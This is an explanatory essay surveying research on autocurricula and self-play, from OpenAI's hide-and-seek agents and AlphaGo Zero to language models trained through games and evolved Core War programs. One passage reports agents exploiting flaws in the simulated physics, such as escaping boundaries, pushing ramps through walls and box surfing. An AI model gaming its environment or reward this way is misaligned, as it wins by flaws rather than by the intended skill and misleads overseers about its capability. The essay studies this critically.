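If Go were played alone, with only black stones and the goal of surrounding as much of the board as possible, the best plan would be to line the edge with stones. A player who discovered this would have nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game has occupied people for thousands of years.

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) use this example to introduce the "problem problem". An agent becomes only as capable as its tasks require, so researchers have to keep designing harder tasks. They propose that in nature, each species' innovations solve this problem by changing the world other species must adapt to.

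Leibo and colleagues define an autocurriculum as a continuing sequence of new tasks that agents create for one another by adapting. They count any change in how well one behavior works compared with another as a new task. An agent that always does what works best will keep trying new behaviors, because what works best keeps changing. The researchers apply the idea to evolving species as well as learning agents, and treat the arms races of Dawkins and Krebs as the competitive kind of autocurriculum.

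Leibo and colleagues doubt that competition always keeps supplying new tasks, however, because opponents may cycle as the Khepera robots did, especially if they forget how to beat old strategies. They ask whether autocurricula will generate enough variety and answer "Perhaps not". Their argument also applies to other animals, so it cannot by itself explain why innovations accumulated so much more in humans than in other apes. They suggest that humans avoided such cycles because culture preserved what earlier generations had learned.

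### Wrestlers, kickers and a gust of wind

Two years earlier, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) had shown in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* that simple contests can produce complicated movement. They trained a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged humanoid in a physics simulator. The agents played four one-on-one games: racing past each other to opposite goals, blocking a runner, sumo wrestling, and taking and saving penalty kicks. An agent usually gained 1,000 points for a win and lost 1,000 for a defeat.

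Humanoid wrestlers learned a steady stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In one run, an agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right in front of the ball, which could fool the defender.

A humanoid that cannot stand will almost never win by accident, so at first the algorithm has no successes to reinforce. Bansal and colleagues therefore started with a reward for basic movement and gradually replaced it:

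reward = α × (reward for basic movement) + (1 − α) × (reward for the result)

The weight on the basic reward, α, falls from 1 to 0 over roughly the first 10–15% of training, and the reward for winning or losing comes only at the end of a match. Agents that kept receiving the basic reward throughout training did much worse. In sumo, for example, they learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. The early reward was necessary, but the agents seem to have gained most of their skill from competing.

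The choice of opponents also mattered. When agents trained only against the latest version of their opponent, one side sometimes pulled ahead early and the other never recovered, as in the disengagement of evolving robots. Humanoid wrestlers did best when they trained against versions from the more recent half of their opponent's history. They won 63% of matches against wrestlers trained in other ways, compared with 25% for those that had faced only the latest version. Ants did best when their opponents were drawn from the whole history. Very long training against one opponent also led to local progress without global progress, producing specialists that did badly against other opponents.

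Bansal and colleagues then tested for transfer by exposing a humanoid wrestler to gusts of wind, which it had never experienced. In the weakest wind, it stayed up for an average of 372 time steps, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained alone to walk. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. The wrestler had clearly learned a skill that was useful outside sumo, but sumo had trained it to resist being pushed, while the other humanoid had only learned to walk. A fairer comparison would use a humanoid trained alone to withstand random shoves.

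### Boxes, ramps and locks

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) gave their agents objects to use. Each episode put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Episodes lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena.

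After that, hiders received 1 point for each step in which they were all out of sight and lost 1 point for each step in which a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points if they strayed too far outside an 18-metre square. No agent received points for using a box or a ramp.

An agent could move, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it, so seekers could not take apart a shelter that hiders had locked. Agents received the positions, sizes and speeds of whatever was in view in front of them, rather than images they would have to interpret, along with readings from 30 distance sensors. They also had a memory that lasted through the episode.

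Every agent on both teams used a copy of the same network, so anything the network learned about dragging boxes as a hider was also available as a seeker. This resembles the general ability that prolonged the simulated arms race between producers and scroungers. When the researchers gave each agent a separate network, all the same strategies still appeared, but after more episodes.

### From running away to surfing on boxes

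The strategies appeared in this order:

| Episodes so far | New strategy | What made it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | Seekers chase and hiders run away | The reward for seeing or staying hidden |
| About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter | Seekers catch sight of hiders that only run |
| About 100 million | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in | Chasing does not work against a closed shelter |
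| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building | Ramps have made shelters unsafe |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | Seekers can no longer move the ramps |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building | Any loose box has become a way in |

An invented example shows how one side's new strategy creates pressure for the other side to change its own. Each seeker gains a point for every step in which the seekers can see a hider and loses a point for every other step. Suppose they can see a hider in 75% of the 144 steps after their release. Each seeker then scores 144 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 72, and dragging a ramp around would waste time. Once the hiders can seal themselves in, chasing scores −144. A seeker that spends 72 steps bringing a ramp and then keeps a hider in view for the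 other 72 scores 0, which is 144 points more than chasing.

Hiders also divided the work, often bringing separate boxes to the same shelter. During the preparation phase, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. But the hiders' average reward kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, because one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all. As with Dawkins's missiles and jammers, success rates alone would not have revealed the improvement. Baker and colleagues identified the stages partly from how far agents moved objects and how many they locked. These measurements show that behaviour changed, but not whether the final agents could beat all the earlier ones.

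The researchers had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage. Quanta Magazine reported that they had predicted chasing, hiding and fort-building, but not what they called box surfing. The simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box can grab the box and move it along with itself.

Agents found other flaws in the simulated physics. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way* that the first versions of the arena had no outer boundary, and hiders learned to grab a wall and back away behind it forever. The designers added boundary walls and a penalty for leaving. Hiders also learned to put ramps out of the seekers' reach by pushing them into a corner at an angle that sent them through the wall. Packt Hub reports that seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right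 angle.

These tricks worked in the simulation, and some created new tasks for the other team. But a skill that depends on a flaw in the simulator is unlikely to be useful elsewhere. An arms race rewards whatever beats the opponent, whether or not it would work under realistic physics.

### The scale of training

The algorithm needed a lot of experience for each update. In the standard setup, each update used 64,000 short stretches of play, and agents took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach the stage of locking ramps. With 32,000, they needed only slightly more episodes but much more time. With 16,000 or 8,000, they did not reach that stage in the episodes allotted, according to OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked.

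One reason may be that a small batch contains too few successful uses of a ramp for the algorithm to distinguish them from luck. Agents also needed a second network, which estimated future rewards during training using information about the whole arena. When the researchers restricted this network to what each agent could see, agents learned to use ramps but got no further with the same amount of computation. How far this arms race went therefore depended on the learning method as well as the competition.

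### Competition compared with curiosity

Agents might also discover tools if they received rewards for exploring. Baker and colleagues tested this with intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, without any opponent to beat. In their main version, the reward for reaching a situation was

reward = 0.1 / √N

where N is the number of times it had occurred. The first occurrence earned 0.1, and the hundredth earned 0.01.

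The results depended on which details were used to decide whether a situation was new. When only the positions of the boxes were included, the agent moved around a lot and pushed boxes to new places. It moved the boxes much less when their rotation and speed were also included, and less again when everything an agent could observe was included. With so many details, an agent can probably find something new without touching a box. Another method, which rewarded agents for situations that a network had not yet learned to predict, did slightly better than counting situations did when everything was included.

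Agents playing hide-and-seek behaved more purposefully than curious agents rewarded for novelty. They built shelters, for example, and researchers did not have to specify which details mattered. But the curious agents had no goal that a shelter would serve. The comparison shows that this contest directed exploration better than a general reward for novelty, but it does not show that the opponents had to keep improving. Testing that would require a control with a skilled opponent that has stopped changing, which the Avida experiment with predators also lacked.

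### Five tests outside the game

Baker and colleagues also tested whether hide-and-seek had taught agents anything useful for other tasks. They compared these agents with agents trained to seek novelty and agents that started from random connections. In four of the five tests, all the agents trained on the new task, so the tests measured whether hide-and-seek gave a head start. In the fifth, a counting test, the original network stayed fixed, and a small added network learned to read the answer from the original network's memory.

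| Test | Task | Result of earlier hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which to lock four boxes, using ramps to cross between rooms | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from a blueprint | Place boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
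| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than training for novelty |
| Shelter construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

The shelter result is the most surprising, because hiders had practised building shelters. OpenAI notes that the agents could place objects precisely in hide-and-seek but could not use this skill in other contexts after a little training. The researchers think the skills had become tangled together in the network, so the algorithm could not easily reuse one without the rest. They suggest the three better results came from reusing ways of representing the arena, which is easier than reusing a whole skill.

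They also tested agents from each of the six stages. Performance on lock and return rose steadily, and agents from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first. This suggests that memory or navigation improved as the arms race went on. On object counting, agents from the first stage did extremely well, but later ones lost the ability.

On the two building tests, agents that had only learned to run and chase did about as well as those that had learned to use boxes and ramps. Any head start in handling objects therefore seems to have come from basic experience of the arena, before the arms race over tools began.

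The agents coped better with small changes to hide-and-seek itself. Their success as hiders declined only gradually when there were four to six hiders, or three or four ramps. This shows some flexibility, but it is weaker evidence of transfer because the goal stayed the same.

### What the designers supplied

The agents were not directly rewarded for using objects, as Baker and colleagues emphasize. However, the designers had provided boxes that could block doors, ramps for getting over walls, and a simple action for locking both in place. The agents combined these in ways the designers had not planned, but they could not make a new kind of tool.

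Small design choices also mattered. Agents needed far more training when the researchers changed the minimum number of long boxes, or let each agent lock objects separately from its team. A further experiment varied the arena itself:

| Teams | Boxes | Walls and rooms | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to three agents | Three to nine, random shapes | Random | 6 |
| One agent | Three to nine, random shapes | Random | 6 |
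| One agent | Seven, fixed shapes | Random | 6 |
| One to three agents | Three to nine, random shapes | None | 4 |
| One agent | Three to nine, random shapes | None | 2 |
| One agent | Seven, fixed shapes | None | 2 |

In the last two settings, hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields. The contest and the reward were the same in every setting, but removing the walls shortened the arms race. Barriers had made no detectable difference to the digital prey in Avida, which could not build anything with them. An environment may matter more when one side can use it to create a new problem for the other.

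Other games in the arena did not always lead to more elaborate building. In one, hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food. They pushed the seekers into a corner and walled them in while the seekers were still immobile, instead of building the large fort around the food that the researchers expected. In another, hiders earned points for eating food that reappeared in different places within a square area. They built forts large enough to cover this area when its sides were a fifth of the arena's length, but when the sides were a quarter of the arena's length, they ignored the food and built small forts for themselves.

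The original game stopped producing new strategies after the hiders learned to lock every box. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the game's strategies were "inherently bounded" and that six stages were probably the limit. They think a richer arena could allow more, but designers would then have to supply the new possibilities, a need that autocurricula were supposed to remove.

### Opponents that do not learn

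In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) tested what happens when only one side learns. Four defenders move sideways along the bottom of a ten-lane grid, while an attacker creates enemy units at the top. The attacker chooses each unit's lane, health, speed and other traits, and uses more energy to create stronger units. The defenders lose if a unit reaches the bottom or any defender dies.

Both sides learned together for 500 episodes in each of 100 runs. Hill then trained each side against an opponent that acted at random, and counted how many episodes included four tactics:

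| Tactic | Both sides learn | Only the side using the tactic learns |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders spread across different lanes | 92.6% | 13.2% |
| At least three defenders gather in one lane | 81.4% | 9.3% |
| Attacker sends units down both sides | 94.0% | 13.7% |
| Attacker places one unit behind another | 98.2% | 21.2% |

Episodes lasted 83 steps on average when both sides learned, and only 14 when the attacker faced random defenders. The shorter episodes gave the attacker less time to use any tactic, but they explain only part of the difference. Per step, the attacker still placed one unit behind another about four times as often when both sides learned (8.01 / 83 compared with 0.328 / 14).

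Hill concludes that mutual adaptation produced these tactics. But an opponent that acts at random is both unskilled and unable to learn, so the experiment cannot show which of these made the difference. Spreading out is of little use against an attacker that seldom threatens both sides at once. The experiment is good evidence that a capable opponent matters, but weaker evidence that the opponent has to adapt. Hill also describes defenders' survival as rising and dipping as each side found new tactics, but the curve is an illustration, not data from a single run.

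Drone racing offers a more closely matched comparison. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), drones trained against a rival won 91.17% of their races on average. Some of their opponents had trained alone by an otherwise identical method. The competitively trained drones did well on tracks with obstacles, but on a figure-eight track they beat the solo-trained drones only 62% of the time. They also had an advantage in the test because the solo-trained drones had never raced against anyone.

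### Letting the world change too

A fixed environment limits an autocurriculum, and several recent projects try to remove that limit. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) notes that growth is still limited by the possible strategies and the agents' capacity to learn. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes that agents' behaviour should reshape the environment, which would then put new pressures on the agents.

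*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that chooses an agent's opponents and environments together. It looks for combinations in which the agent falls well short of the best possible result. In a game of laser tag, it first chose larger mazes with more walls. As the opponents improved, it switched to smaller mazes, where the agent met its opponents sooner and more often. The most useful environment therefore changed with the opponents, but MAESTRO could choose only from the kinds of maze its designers had made possible.

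*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and Persson, 2026) uses language models to write both the environments and the programs that act in them. New environments expose weaknesses in the programs, which new programs then overcome. To prevent forgetting, the method keeps a mixture of programs that does as well as possible against the whole set of environments. Sygkounas and colleagues report that environments and programs became more complex together. Because the environment is also an opponent, the race need not end when agents have used everything in one arena.

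Researchers now also use the word "autocurriculum" when no rival sets the tasks. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) uses a multi-modal LLM to review videos of cooperating agents and choose their next task. This method outperformed others that relied on numerical scores, but the comparison does not test whether competition can keep producing new tasks.

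Agents can now start hide-and-seek with knowledge from earlier training. *AgentGarten* (2026) had one hider and one seeker take turns in a version of the arena, using only what they could see. After each round of five games, each agent wrote notes on what had worked, and later agents used these notes. Hiders built a shelter by the fourth round (at most 20 games), and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by the tenth (at most 50 games).

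As *AgentGarten* acknowledges, comparing this with 25 and 100 million episodes is unfair. The 2019 agents had to discover everything in the arena, while the newer ones had already learned from web data what ramps and barriers were for. Their main difficulty was applying that knowledge. *AgentGarten* gives timings only for shelters and ramps, so it doesn't show whether competition would have taken the newer agents beyond the six earlier stages.

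## Self-play from board games to language models

Playing hide-and-seek taught agents to use boxes and ramps, but gave them little advantage in other tasks. Self-play, in which an agent trains against itself, its past versions or agents learning alongside it, has produced far more skilful players of board and video games. Most of these players can only play their game, so researchers cannot test whether competition made them more capable in general. Language models make the test possible because they can attempt both a card game and an algebra problem.

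### Learning Go from random play

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and had no human games to copy. Silver and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. Its neural network looked at a position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, concentrating on moves that the network rated highly or that had led to good positions. It then chose between moves according to how often the simulations had tried them:

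share of a move = N^(1/T) / (sum of N^(1/T) over all legal moves)

where N is the number of simulations that tried the move, and T controls how strongly the program prefers the most-tried one. If T is 1 and the simulations tried three moves 1,200, 300 and 100 times, their shares are 75%, 19% and 6%. If the network had given the first move only 40%, training moved that figure towards 75%. The network also learned to predict the winner. A better network made the next search better, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

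Self-play can start from random play because even a random game has a winner. AlphaGo Zero's opponent was always about as good as AlphaGo Zero itself, so neither side could get so far ahead that learning stopped, as happened with some evolving robots. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

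Self-play combined with search can therefore produce expert skill from little more than the rules. But the skill was limited to Go, because the network could only take in Go positions and output Go moves and predictions. DeepMind later used the same method for chess and shogi, but had to train a new network for each game.

### Why AlphaStar needed a league

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map they can only partly see. An army that beats one opponent may lose to another, so an agent that trains only against the latest version of itself can cycle between strategies, as the Khepera robots did.

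DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) trained in a league. According to *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, its main agents played against past versions, which prevented forgetting, and against "exploiters" that targeted the main agents' weaknesses. An exploiter did not have to be good against anyone else. Similar specialists had easily beaten Nolfi and Floreano's best robots, but the league used its exploiters to strengthen the main agents.

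AlphaStar surpassed 99.8% of ranked human players, but it began by imitating human games, so its success does not show that competition alone could have produced this skill.

### Driving among copies of oneself

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) applied self-play to driving in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulated cars shared roads with other cars controlled by the same learning program, and covered 1.6 billion kilometres in total. Training used no human driving data, but the program beat earlier systems on three independent benchmarks, which included scenes recorded from real traffic. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

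The program drove well among unfamiliar drivers, so it had not merely learned to get along with copies of itself. But drivers are only partly rivals, because they have separate destinations and both lose if they crash. The result is therefore better evidence for learning among other learners than for an arms race.

### Three games and eight tests

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, tested whether competition could improve reasoning outside the contest. They started with language models, which had already learned from large amounts of text, and trained them on three two-player games:

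- Tic-tac-toe.
- Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker with three cards.
- Simple Negotiation, in which players trade resources that they value differently.

One model played both sides. On each turn, it wrote out its reasoning and then gave a move. The winner scored 1, the loser scored −1, and both scored 0 for a draw. Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to produce the text, including the reasoning, that had led to success.

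Some roles make winning easier, so Liu and colleagues compared each result with the average for that role in that game:

advantage = result − average result for this role

If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages a score of 0.4 and the second −0.4, subtracting each player's average makes a win count as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its scores on other tests fell.

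After 400 training steps, the researchers gave the models six mathematics tests, a graduate-level science test and a test of broad knowledge. They also trained models to copy 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table shows average scores across the eight tests.

| Model | Before training | After copying games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
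| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

None of the games contained the test problems, so the transfer is much broader than in hide-and-seek. Playing only poker raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, almost as high as playing all three games did.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the games taught the model ways of reasoning. Another language model, GPT-4.1, looked for three patterns in game transcripts and mathematics solutions. In those from late in training, it found case-by-case reasoning in 72% of games and 71% of solutions, and expected-value calculations in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. The same patterns occur in both places, but these figures don't show that the model learned them from the games or that they caused the better scores.

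### Opponents that stay the same

The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B-Base against opponents that did not learn. Training against random moves failed completely. Training against two fixed language models helped at first, but progress levelled off and the gains were smaller than with self-play.

This is closer to the control missing from the Avida experiment with predators, but the fixed opponents also differed in strength from the self-play opponents. Sixteen steps into training, the model won none of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, so it had few successes to learn from. By step 384 it won 62.5%, which Liu and colleagues interpret as exploiting a static opponent. In self-play, the model won 51–52% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier, so it always had a well-matched opponent. Self-play's advantage could come from this match in strength, from the opponent's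 changing tactics, or from both.

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar advantage for self-play over training against fixed expert opponents. A model that learned tic-tac-toe against a fixed expert became better at tic-tac-toe than one that learned by self-play, but worse at Connect Four, which neither had practised. Moving first in Connect Four, it scored 20, compared with 31 for the self-play model. A model that learned poker against a fixed expert scored zero in all five other games, which looks more like a breakdown in training than a narrow skill.

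Neither study replayed a changing series of opponents from another run, which Zaman and colleagues did with digital parasites. Such a replay would keep the opponents' variety and gradual increase in difficulty but remove their ability to respond.

Yuan and colleagues also trained a model on a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which both players share a score. The model's average on reasoning tests rose from 60.7 to 62.1. Training on poker alone raised the average to 61.4, and on tic-tac-toe to 63.5. The differences are small, but an opponent does not seem to be necessary for this kind of transfer.

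### Smaller gains and simpler teachers

*Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the SPIRAL experiment and got weaker results, using the original code to train Qwen3-4B-Base on the same three games. Across the same eight tests, the average of its reported scores rose from 33.1 to 37.5, a gain of 4.4 points instead of 10.5. About half of this gain came from one mathematics test, Minerva, where the score rose from 24.3 to 42.3. On two tests of competition problems, the score stayed at 10 on AIME24, which is difficult, and fell from 50 to 45 on AMC-23. These tests have so few questions that one or two answers can change a score by five points. Feng and colleagues used fewer and less powerful processors, and differences in training may explain part of the gap between the two experiments.

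Feng and colleagues argue that rewarding only wins reinforces tricks that work in one game as much as reasoning that works elsewhere. One player may fold because a bet usually means a strong hand, and another because it has calculated the expected value of each choice. If both win, they get the same reward. Feng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 judge how general the reasoning was and whether it developed during the game, and they gave more weight to games that scored well. The average rose to 43.3. But GPT-4 had learned what good reasoning looks like from human text, so this extra improvement did not come from competition alone.

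Two later studies suggest that much of the benefit can come from copying a good teacher. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 26 new games, and first trained smaller models to copy how Qwen3-32B played them. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score across 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play then added 2.4 points. Copying therefore produced 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained, although self-play came second and had less room for improvement.

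Copying solutions to ordinary reasoning problems worked almost as well, reaching 60.8. The score fell to 28.8 when the model copied only the moves, without the teacher's reasoning. The useful part was therefore the written reasoning, which the teacher had not learned from these games. Results also depended on the model. Mistral-Nemo rose from 43.1 to 47.9 after copying games, but to 53.7 after copying solutions to ordinary problems.

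Training on a wider variety of games also helped. With the same number of games to copy, the average rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23. This supports the idea that varied contests encourage transfer, although the student here was copying rather than competing.

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) instead used teachers that had learned entirely through self-play. They trained game-playing programs in the tradition of AlphaGo Zero, then converted the programs' searches into written explanations of good moves, alternatives and likely replies. A language model used these explanations to improve its own answers. With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6.

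A simple program following fixed rules was nearly as good a mathematics teacher as the self-play model. Its explanations raised the student's average by 9.8 points to 33.9, compared with a gain of 12.5 points from the self-play teacher. Most of the gain in mathematics therefore did not require a teacher trained through competition. The self-play teacher had a bigger advantage in unfamiliar games, where its student won 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the student taught by the fixed-rule program. Neither teacher improved Llama-3.1-8B in mathematics, and a version of Qwen3-8B that already reasoned at length gained almost nothing.

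### Setting problems and judging answers

Researchers also use the term "self-play" when there is no contest between rivals. In one method, a model learns to improve on its own earlier answers by making them more like a set of good examples. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) treats this kind of training as imitation. In a test with six rounds, improvement levelled off after the third, as one would expect if the examples limit how much the model can improve.

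A model can also invent problems for itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, had one language model both write small interactive programs and learn to solve the tasks in them. The designer's reward was

reward = solver's score with a hint − solver's score without it

If the solver succeeds 80% of the time with a hint and 30% without one, the designer earns 0.5. It earns 0 if the task is impossible or the solver always completes it, because the hint makes no difference. A designer rewarded only for the solver's failures would choose impossible tasks. SPADE avoids this by making the designer more like a teacher than an opponent.

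The largest model in the study scored 5.3 points higher on average across eight tests than the best alternative trained on fixed tasks. This supports adapting the tasks to the learner, but the task designer and the learner never compete in the same game. The designer also needed documents from a large text collection, partly because a model has difficulty setting problems beyond its own knowledge.

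*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is harder to classify. Programs built around language models edit their own code, and the system keeps the versions that perform best. Coders write software and a reviewer judges it. The reviewer stays fixed for a while so that all coders face the same standard. A new reviewer can then replace it by doing better on a fixed set of public patches, or code changes, that are already known to have been accepted or rejected.

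This is co-evolution, because better reviewers change which coders succeed. But both can do well if the coder writes good code and the reviewer recognizes it. Iacob and colleagues added some rivalry by also rewarding each new reviewer for rejecting patches that its predecessor had accepted. Without the fixed set, a reviewer could score well by rejecting everything.

The resulting coder solved 82.1% of unseen tasks in DeepSWE, a software benchmark, compared with 75.0% for a similar search without an evolving reviewer. The reviewer also gave the search a second source of feedback, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reviewer's evolution, and it is even weaker evidence about the effect of rivalry.

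### When each side ignores the other's score

Even two sides with opposing instructions may not be in an arms race. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, evolved written rules for two teams of language-model agents. In one of their two settings, the teams gathered resources and built projects on a grid, where they could also attack and steal. Each team's score was

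score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × attacks on teammates

This formula does not directly reward a team for harming its opponent. The researchers kept the Blue team's rules fixed and evolved the Red team's from a hostile starting point. Over 30 generations, the correlation between the teams' scores was only +0.088. Red raised its score from 0.48 to 0.60 within seven generations, mainly by becoming more productive, but it did not become a better opponent.

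Kumar and colleagues then selected rules by each team's own score minus the other's. In an invented example, both teams score 0.60, and an attack by Red would reduce its own score to 0.55 and Blue's to 0.40. The original formula selects against the attack because Red's score falls by 0.05, while the new one favours it because Red gains a lead of 0.15.

The public goods game itself did not need this change. Three agents on each team could put money into a shared pool, which grew by half and was divided equally among all six. Cooperators could also pay to punish free-riders. One team's choices directly affected the other's payoff, but conflict did not escalate. Both teams' scores rose to about 0.78, from 0.37 for the cooperators and 0.18 for the free-riders. The free-riders seem to have learned that contributing was better than being punished.

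An arms race needs two changing sides that affect each other. One side must also gain from improvements that make things harder for the other. Zero-sum games such as tic-tac-toe guarantee this, because one player's win is the other's loss.

### Abilities learned from human text

The main limitation of all the experiments with language models is that the models had already been trained on text containing mathematics, explanations of probability and probably advice on poker. It is therefore unclear whether self-play taught them to reason or led them to use reasoning they had already learned.

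SPIRAL contains some evidence for the second explanation. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base did worse against Gemini-2.0-Flash than a player making random moves, in both tic-tac-toe and poker. It won only 0.2% of games of Pig Dice, a simple game of chance. After training on any one of the three games, it won at least 97% of the time. A version of the model with ordinary training in following instructions also won 97.6%. Such a large jump, whichever game the model had practised, suggests that it had mainly learned to follow instructions and give valid moves.

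The differences between models also suggest that what a model learned beforehand affects how much it gains from competition. Qwen models gained the most in mathematics, while Llama-3.1-8B gained little from SPIRAL and nothing from the explanations of Molfetta and colleagues. Octothinker, a Llama model with additional training on mathematical text, gained 8.0 points from SPIRAL. However, Llama-3.1-8B had already learned to follow instructions, so comparing it with Octothinker doesn't isolate the effect of the mathematical training.

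Bringing out an existing ability can still be an improvement. Evolution also works on animals that already have brains, and Dawkins was trying to explain why brains grew, not how the first one appeared. But a language model gets its starting abilities from text written by intelligent people. Experiments that begin with such a model can test whether competition improves intelligence, but not whether competition creates it. The same limit applies when a language model writes programs that compete with each other.

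AlphaGo Zero and the hide-and-seek agents avoid this problem because they started with random networks, but neither showed much general ability. A stricter test with language models would be to remove examples of a skill, such as calculating expected values, from the training text and then check whether a model could learn the skill by playing poker and use it in mathematics.

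## Programs that fight in Core War and programs that stop stealing

An evolutionary algorithm can also use a language model to mutate programs, keeping the versions that score best. In a 2026 experiment, this method produced programs that destroy each other inside a simulated computer. Another 2026 experiment, which used no language model, started with random code and let programs steal energy from each other. Stealing brought an immediate gain but mostly stayed uncommon.

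### Fighting inside a computer's memory

Core War is a programming game from 1984. Players write short programs, called warriors, and a simulator places them at random in a circular memory that usually has 8,000 cells. Each cell holds one instruction. The simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn, and the last warrior still running wins.

A warrior can write to any cell, including those that hold its rival's code. It attacks by writing an instruction called DAT, which stops any process that executes it. Some warriors scatter DATs throughout the memory, while others scan for their rival first. For defence, a warrior can copy itself to several places or split into many processes, all of which the rival has to stop.

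Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, ran an arms race in this game. They started with one warrior and evolved a second to beat it. They then evolved a third that had to do well against both of the others in the same memory, and every later round added one more opponent. A fight could last 80,000 steps, and at each step the surviving warriors shared a fixed number of points:

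points per survivor = (warriors at the start / 80,000) / warriors still running

Suppose two warriors fight and one dies after 20,000 steps. By then, each has scored 20,000 × 1/80,000 = 0.25. The survivor scores another 60,000 × 2/80,000 = 1.5, for a total of 1.75. A warrior therefore does best if it survives and kills its rivals early.

GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from 2025, supplied the mutations by modifying a warrior's code with the help of a short manual. The algorithm sorted warriors by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, and each new version competed only with the best warrior of its own type. This gave new strategies time to improve while they were still weak. Without the sorting, each round produced weaker warriors.

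### Specialists and all-rounders

Without evolution, GPT-4.1 mini was a poor Core War player. A single program it wrote beat an average of 1.7% of 294 human-written warriors, and the warriors from eight attempts together beat 22.1%.

They then ran evolution separately against each of the 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 rewriting steps per opponent. For 96.3% of the human-written warriors, at least one evolved warrior could win or tie, but the average evolved warrior could beat or tie only 27.9% of the 294. Rock-paper-scissors has the same gap, since together the three moves beat every opponent, although each beats only one.

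The full arms race produced winners that did well against a wider range of opponents. Kumar and colleagues ran it 96 times, each time starting from a different human warrior, and tested each round's winner in single fights against a collection of 317 human warriors. The average share of the collection that the winners beat or tied rose over the rounds. One winner beat 80.1% of the human warriors and tied with another 4.4%.

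These later winners had also gone through more rounds of rewriting, so comparing them with the 27.9% average cannot separate the effect of new opponents from that of a longer search. A fairer control would keep rewriting warriors against the original opponent for the same number of rounds.

Archives of past opponents reduced cycling among Core War warriors, as they had among evolved robots. When new warriors faced up to ten past champions, they formed 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors loops than when they faced only the latest one. Breadth rose even when the latest champion was the only opponent, but every round could still start from the code of all earlier champions, so old solutions remained available.

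Warriors from different runs also came to behave more alike, though their code did not become more similar. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against human-written warriors, and these scores became more similar across runs. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, a summary for general readers, compares this with birds and bats, which evolved wings separately.

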